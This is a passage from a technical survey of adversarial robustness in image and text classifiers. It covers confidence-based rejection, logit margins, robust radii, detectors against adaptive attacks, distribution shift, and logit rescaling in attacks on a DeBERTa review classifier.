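If $\rho = 1$, this share is at most 43% for a confidence of 0.9 and at most 22% for 0.99. For a confidence of 0.5 the formula gives 144%, which is no limit because a share can't exceed 100%. So a model that is only moderately robust may still make many wrong predictions under attack, but fewer of them can be highly confident. The bound tightens slowly as confidence rises, and it depends on the true worst-case loss, which training can only estimate.

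To test this, Wu and colleagues took a standard CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one, and searched for changes to images that would produce a wrong prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9. When each pixel value could change by at most about 0.03 (roughly 8/255), they found such a change for 277 of 300 images on the standard network and for 26 on the adversarially trained one.

They then took 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly and looked for the most confident wrong prediction near each. The table shows the share of images with a successful attack, before and after rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold.

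| Perturbation limit | Confidence threshold | Successful attacks before rejection | After rejection | Clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

Rejection worked well for small perturbations but poorly at 0.03, the limit used in training. It hardly worked in the standard network, where attacks succeeded on 98.9% of the images even with a perturbation limit of 0.01 and a rejection threshold of 0.99.

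For the adversarially trained network at a limit of 0.03, the first experiment found confident mistakes near 9% of images and the second near 30%. The experiments used different attacks, and the first attack probably missed many of these mistakes. The paper's statistical estimate that at most about 19% of inputs have such a mistake nearby relies on the first attack, so it is too low.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) note in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the perturbation limit but does not constrain the network's predictions beyond it. Adversarial examples often lie just outside this limit, where the network may be confident in a wrong class.

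Their method instead trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. For a perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$, the training target puts a weight of

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)^{\!\rho}$$

on the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over all classes (here $\rho$ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls, not the average loss above). With $\rho = 10$, the weight is already down to about 0.001 at half the limit. At test time, the system rejects predictions with low confidence.

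Stutz and colleagues tested this defence with attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class, using seven attacks for each norm and up to 50 restarts. They trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but robustness also improved against larger perturbations and against attacks in other norms. However, confidence in such a network is meant to fall with distance from a clean image, even where the nearest decision boundary is still far away, so low confidence suggests tampering rather than a small robust radius.

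### When the attacker optimises against the score

A score can work on nearly every clean image and still fail under attack, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose only one perturbation in a million changes the prediction and leaves the score looking normal. Random noise would almost never produce it, and a test on clean images would not reveal it. An attacker who knows the score can use gradients to search directly for such a perturbation, because confidence, margin and energy are smooth functions of the logits almost everywhere.

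Beadini and Masi's energy threshold detected 98.38% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and falsely flagged 1.62% of clean ones. Against APGD, a variant of the same attack, detection fell to 85.45%. They then designed an attack that also took energy into account. It still reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, but the energies of clean and attacked images now largely overlapped, and they called the detector "worthless" against it. The low energy of PGD images was a side effect of the attack's loss, and an attack can succeed without it.

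The margin is harder to fake if the slope is small. To get past a detector that rejects margins below $\lambda$, an attacker must turn a lead of $m$ for the original class into a lead of at least $\lambda$ for another. If the logits have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant $L$, this takes a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{m + \lambda}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

by the same argument that gives the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The threshold thus adds a guaranteed distance of $\lambda/(\sqrt2\,L)$ whatever the attack. Without a useful bound on the slope, the added distance may be tiny. In the ResNet-56 example from Brau and colleagues, the margin vanished within a distance of about 0.07. If it grew equally fast on the other side, another 0.07 would give the wrong class the same lead, for a total well below the usual test size of 0.5.

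More elaborate detectors also struggle when attackers know how they work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, note that confidence and energy can miss attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They train a second network, the verifier, on examples that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. Their system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier predicted.

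The verifier did substantially better than confidence or energy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks aimed at each detector's own score. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it still missed 57% of the successful adversarial examples. It missed 96% under an $\ell_2$ attack of a kind it was not trained on.

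## Whether the correlation holds for other models and data

The evidence that logits rank inputs by robust radius comes mainly from adversarially trained image classifiers. In standard models, confidence also tends to rise with the radius, but the two don't rank images in the same order. There is less evidence for corrupted images and text, and most of it concerns mistakes or the success of attacks rather than individual radii.

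### Standard models

Standard models are often very confident even though their radii are tiny. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated $\ell_\infty$ radii for a standard ResNet-18 and found a median of 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.00089 is less than a quarter of one brightness step and about 35 times smaller than the usual test perturbation of 8/255.

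An attack at 8/255 fools a standard model on almost every image, so it can't show whether confidence rises with the radius when radii are that small. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate an $\ell_2$ radius for each test image. It did this for standard networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then sorted the images by radius into ten equal groups.

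On all three datasets, average confidence and accuracy both rose with the radius. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest for the most fragile images, those with the smallest radii. ImageNet was a partial exception, because confidence matched accuracy fairly well in its most fragile group.

Group averages can rise steadily even if confidence ranks individual images poorly. A Kendall's tau of about 0.2 means that confidence and radius order six in ten pairs of images the same way. With normally distributed scores, that would be enough to produce a visible rise across ten groups of 1,000 images. Misclassified images may also account for part of the trend, since they tend to have both small radii and low confidence. Qin and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, either for all images or for the correctly classified ones alone.

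Confidence is almost useless for ranking training images. Qin and colleagues note that it is close to 100% for all of them, so they sort their training set by radius instead.

### The radius as a detector of mistakes

Yan and Weng use the radius, instead of the usual softmax confidence, to decide which predictions to trust. Their experiments also test whether radius and confidence contain the same information. If both ranked a network's predictions in the same order, they would detect its mistakes equally well, and measuring the radius would add nothing.

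Yan and Weng estimate a radius by computing the gradient of the loss once and moving the image in the direction of the gradient's sign. They double the step until the prediction changes, then narrow the distance by binary search. This takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes per image.

They also propose a training method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), to make the radius a better detector. Like adversarial training, it perturbs correctly classified training images to raise their loss, but it perturbs misclassified ones to lower their loss. This is meant to push the boundary away from correct predictions while keeping it close to mistakes. The perturbation limit is only 0.001.

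The table compares the two scores on the same RAT-trained networks, with all values in percent. AUROC and false alarms are defined as before, except that they now measure how well each score separates mistakes from correct predictions, and the threshold catches 95% of the mistakes.

| Data and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, confidence | False alarms, radius | False alarms, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
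| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.85 | 93.73 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.80 | 94.12 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.28 | 89.35 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.65 | 86.79 | 53.1 | 47.4 |

The estimated radius detects mistakes better than confidence on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100, and less well on ImageNet. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the images, so the differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mean that the two scores rank images differently there. The rankings may also differ on CIFAR-100, because two scores can miss different mistakes and still have similar AUROCs.

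The result on ImageNet may partly reflect poor estimates of the radius, since searching in one direction can greatly overstate it. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, replacing the single gradient step with PGD raised the AUROC of the radius from 95.85% to 96.49%, and FAB reached 96.34%. Yan and Weng report these comparisons only for CIFAR-10.

RAT is meant to make the radius informative, so the results for ordinary training are a fairer test of standard models. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with ordinary training, the radius had an AUROC of 92.61%, compared with 89.80% for softmax confidence. Tuning the softmax temperature raised the AUROC for confidence to 91.32%, closing more than half of the gap. Some of the radius's advantage therefore came from a badly chosen temperature. When there are three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence.

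Yan and Weng also compared confidence and the radius using only predictions above a confidence cut-off. As they raised the cut-off, both scores became worse at detecting mistakes, but the radius declined less. This is more direct evidence that the radius contains information that confidence lacks, because the remaining predictions all have similar confidence.

### Which images get high confidence

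Standard and adversarially trained models are confident about different images. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained three standard and three adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ranked the test images in each class by each model's confidence. Between standard and adversarially trained models, 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half of the largest possible difference, compared with 1.1% among the adversarially trained models.

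Two unrelated rankings would put 25% of images that far apart, so the two kinds of model agree somewhat, but much less than adversarially trained models agree with each other. The adversarially trained models were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the standard models were most confident about a more varied set of images.

Each model has its own decision boundary and radii, so the two rankings can disagree and both be right. But the disagreement makes a standard model's confidence a doubtful guide to the radii of a robust model, even one with the same architecture.

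Seguin and colleagues also grouped images by logit margin and attacked them. In the adversarially trained models, images with wide margins were much more likely to keep their correct label, but in the standard models, accuracy under attack was zero at every margin.

### Random noise and the worst case

Most disturbances in practice, such as sensor noise, are not aimed at the decision boundary. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification*, measure the share of random nearby inputs that keep the original prediction:

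$$p_\sigma(x) = P_{\delta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\hat y(x+\delta) = \hat y(x)\big].$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, average-case robustness equals $\Phi(r_2(x)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the robust radius.

However, an image can be very stable under noise and still have a tiny radius. In $d$ dimensions, the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ but typically moves the image by only about $\sigma$ in any one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Noise ten times as long as the radius therefore typically moves the image only 18% of the way to a flat boundary, and the chance of crossing it is less than one in ten million. An attacker needs only a tenth of that length because the whole perturbation points towards the boundary.

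In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in networks that separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images, and they then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. At least one random perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of them when the perturbations were up to twice as long as the successful attack. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values instead of 3,072, the share at ten times the length was only 2.5% for a ResNet-50.

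If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the attack's length would flip only about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images. The observed share is much higher, which suggests that the boundary is curved or that the attack overstated many radii.

The same geometry makes random noise a poor way to rank small radii. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.05 gives an average-case robustness of 0.9999997, and a boundary at 0.1 gives a value even closer to 1. A test with 10,000 noisy copies, the number Han and colleagues needed for their networks, would almost certainly give an estimate of 100% for both.

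Softmax confidence doesn't track even average-case robustness well. Han and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two in a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Penalising large gradients during training strengthened the correlation, but they still describe it as mild.

Differences in slope can affect whether the correlation holds. Han and colleagues approximate average-case robustness by taking the difference between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit, dividing it by $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of the input noise) times the slope of that difference, and then applying a function close to softmax. Ordinary softmax uses the logit differences without the slopes. Han and colleagues prove that softmax can match their estimate in a restricted linear case where the slopes are equal and the decision boundaries are perpendicular.

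They also trained a small network to tell images with high average-case robustness from those with low, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of network was right only 58% of the time when the images were grouped by softmax confidence instead. Average-case robustness is therefore easier to predict from an image's appearance than softmax confidence is, perhaps because robust images tend to have bright objects that contrast with the background. The experiment doesn't measure how well confidence predicts robustness.

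The logit margin correlates more strongly with label stability when the changes to the image are mild. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six small changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Across their models, the Spearman rank correlation (which also runs from −1 to 1) between the margin and the share of changes that left the predicted label the same averaged 0.55.

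The study also found that stability added almost nothing to the logits for detecting mistakes on clean images. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, a score based on stability had an average AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence, 87.4% for the margin and 78.4% for energy. Among images with similar margins, the changes moved the logits of correct and incorrect predictions by about the same amount.

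This doesn't contradict the results of Yan and Weng, because a slight rotation or blur isn't aimed at the boundary.

### Training that reshapes the logits

Some training methods change the logits directly to try to make a model more robust. Label smoothing takes a small part of the correct class's target probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 91$, or about 4.5, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

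A network with wider leads can get closer to this target by shrinking all its logits, which lowers its confidence without moving the boundary. Shrinking the logits also reduces the penalty that logit squeezing puts on large logits and the penalty that logit pairing puts on differences between the logits of two inputs, such as an image and its attacked version. These methods enlarge radii only if training also moves the boundary.

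Stronger attacks undermined the promising early results. Seguin and colleagues summarise later studies that found label smoothing hides the gradients that attacks follow and protects against only a few kinds of attack. Other researchers cast doubt on the robustness of logit pairing and, by extension, of logit squeezing. One study argued that label smoothing and logit squeezing are insufficient alone but give substantial robustness when training also adds Gaussian noise to the images.

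Training on more detailed targets can transfer robustness. Seguin and colleagues trained a new network on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained one, and the new network became partly robust. Shuffling or averaging the logits of the less likely classes could weaken or remove this robustness. It therefore depends partly on how the adversarially trained network ranks the wrong classes for each image, and a uniform penalty on logits can't supply that ranking.

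Training a network for wider logit margins can scale up its logits without increasing its robust radius. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds a penalty of $\max(0, 1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the correct logit minus the largest other logit. Doubling every logit turns a margin of 0.5 into 1 and removes the penalty, but leaves the radius unchanged. The method also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities when the image is perturbed, and this second penalty depends more directly on the network's behaviour around the image.

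Qin and colleagues use the radius to correct confidence. They group training images by their radii in a standard network and soften the labels more in groups where confidence exceeds accuracy on validation images. This improves calibration, and it could make confidence a better guide to the radius by reducing overconfidence on images with small radii. But the method adjusts confidence to match accuracy, so it doesn't necessarily enlarge any radius.

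### Distribution shift

Confidence can become much less reliable when test images differ from the training data. Kalita and Singh tested 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption. On images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Their stability score detected mistakes better than the margin on these images, by 5 to 11 points of AUROC, but was about 4 points worse than the margin on blurred images.

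The most useful single test on noisy images was to blur them and see how the prediction changed, which gave an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes probably depended on it. However, when Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on the other families of corruption and tested it on noise, adding stability improved the AUROC by only 0.2 points. A developer would need labelled examples of similar corruption to benefit.

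Yan and Weng report that their method detected mistakes better than the other scores on all 15 corruptions they tested. But neither paper compares logit margins with worst-case radii on corrupted images, so we don't know how well the margin ranks radii under shift.

Margin thresholds set on clean images may also stop being useful. Kalita and Singh derive a threshold from the inequality behind Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate, but they measure how far the logits move instead of bounding the movement with a Lipschitz constant. For each image in a calibration set, they record $\sqrt2$ times the largest movement under the six mild changes. They set the threshold near the 95th percentile of these values and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it.

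If new images resemble the calibration images, the probability that an image is certified and its prediction still flips is at most 5%. This held in all 84 test runs, and the rule certified 23.2% of clean images on average. Thresholds set on clean data certified at most 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though none of those predictions flipped. The guarantee covers only the six changes, not adversarial perturbations.

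A shift in how common the classes are causes a different problem, in which predictions are stable but often wrong. On retinal scans, a ResNet-18 in the same study kept 91% of its labels under the mild changes but was right only 63% of the time. Drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans and 25% of the test scans, and the network correctly classified only 12% of the drusen cases.

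Correcting the logits for the new class frequencies raised the recognition of drusen from 14% to 53% on average across the models tested. The correction moves the decision boundary because it adds a different constant to each class's logit, whereas adding the same constant to every logit would not. A scan labelled normal changes to drusen if drusen had the second-highest logit and was less than about 1.8 below normal. A scan's robust radius therefore depends on the class frequencies the developer assumes.

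### Text classifiers and language models

Like a graph, a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so the radius has to count edits or use some other measure of difference. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it as the size of the smallest successful perturbation. It calls a text attackable if this size is below one threshold and robust if it is above a higher one. The measure of size depends on the attack, so a text's radius under word substitutions may not be comparable with its radius under misspellings.

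If the radius is measured in changed words, many texts will have the same radius, and the margin can't usefully rank those texts against each other. There is also no gradient with respect to a whole-word change, so the ratio of margin to slope doesn't apply directly.

A bound on the change in the scores still gives a guarantee. *FragileFlow* (2026) studies large pretrained models that classify by comparing the scores of a few answer words. It proves that a correct prediction survives if its margin is more than twice the largest change in any class's score. If no single word substitution can change any score by more than 0.5, whatever substitutions came before, then each one lowers the margin by at most 1, and changing a correct prediction with a margin of 4 takes at least four substitutions.

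Rescaling the logits can make attacks on text models fail, as it did for the image networks of Walter and colleagues. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a DeBERTa language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 89.0% on the original reviews and 17.8% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant raised its accuracy under attack to 54.4%.

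TextFooler looks for words whose replacement lowers the model's confidence, so it had little signal to follow when confidence was close to 100% for almost every text. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the logits to a normal range during the search and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident model, its accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The same correction cut the accuracy of a model trained with a published adversarial training method from 56.5% to 18.4%.

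Very low confidence also made the model look more robust. When Raina and colleagues shrank the logits until average confidence was almost exactly 50%, accuracy under an attack that misspells words rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Accuracy fell to 22.0% when they chose a better scale for the attack's search.

Changing the scale during training had a more lasting effect. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 when computing the training loss, which pushes the network to produce logits much further apart. After they corrected the scale for the attack, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a similar model trained without the division. Accuracy on the original reviews fell by one point. Rescaling alone can't explain this gain in robustness, so training probably also moved the boundary. But these figures are averages over all the reviews, so they don't show whether the reviews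 with the widest margins needed the most edits.
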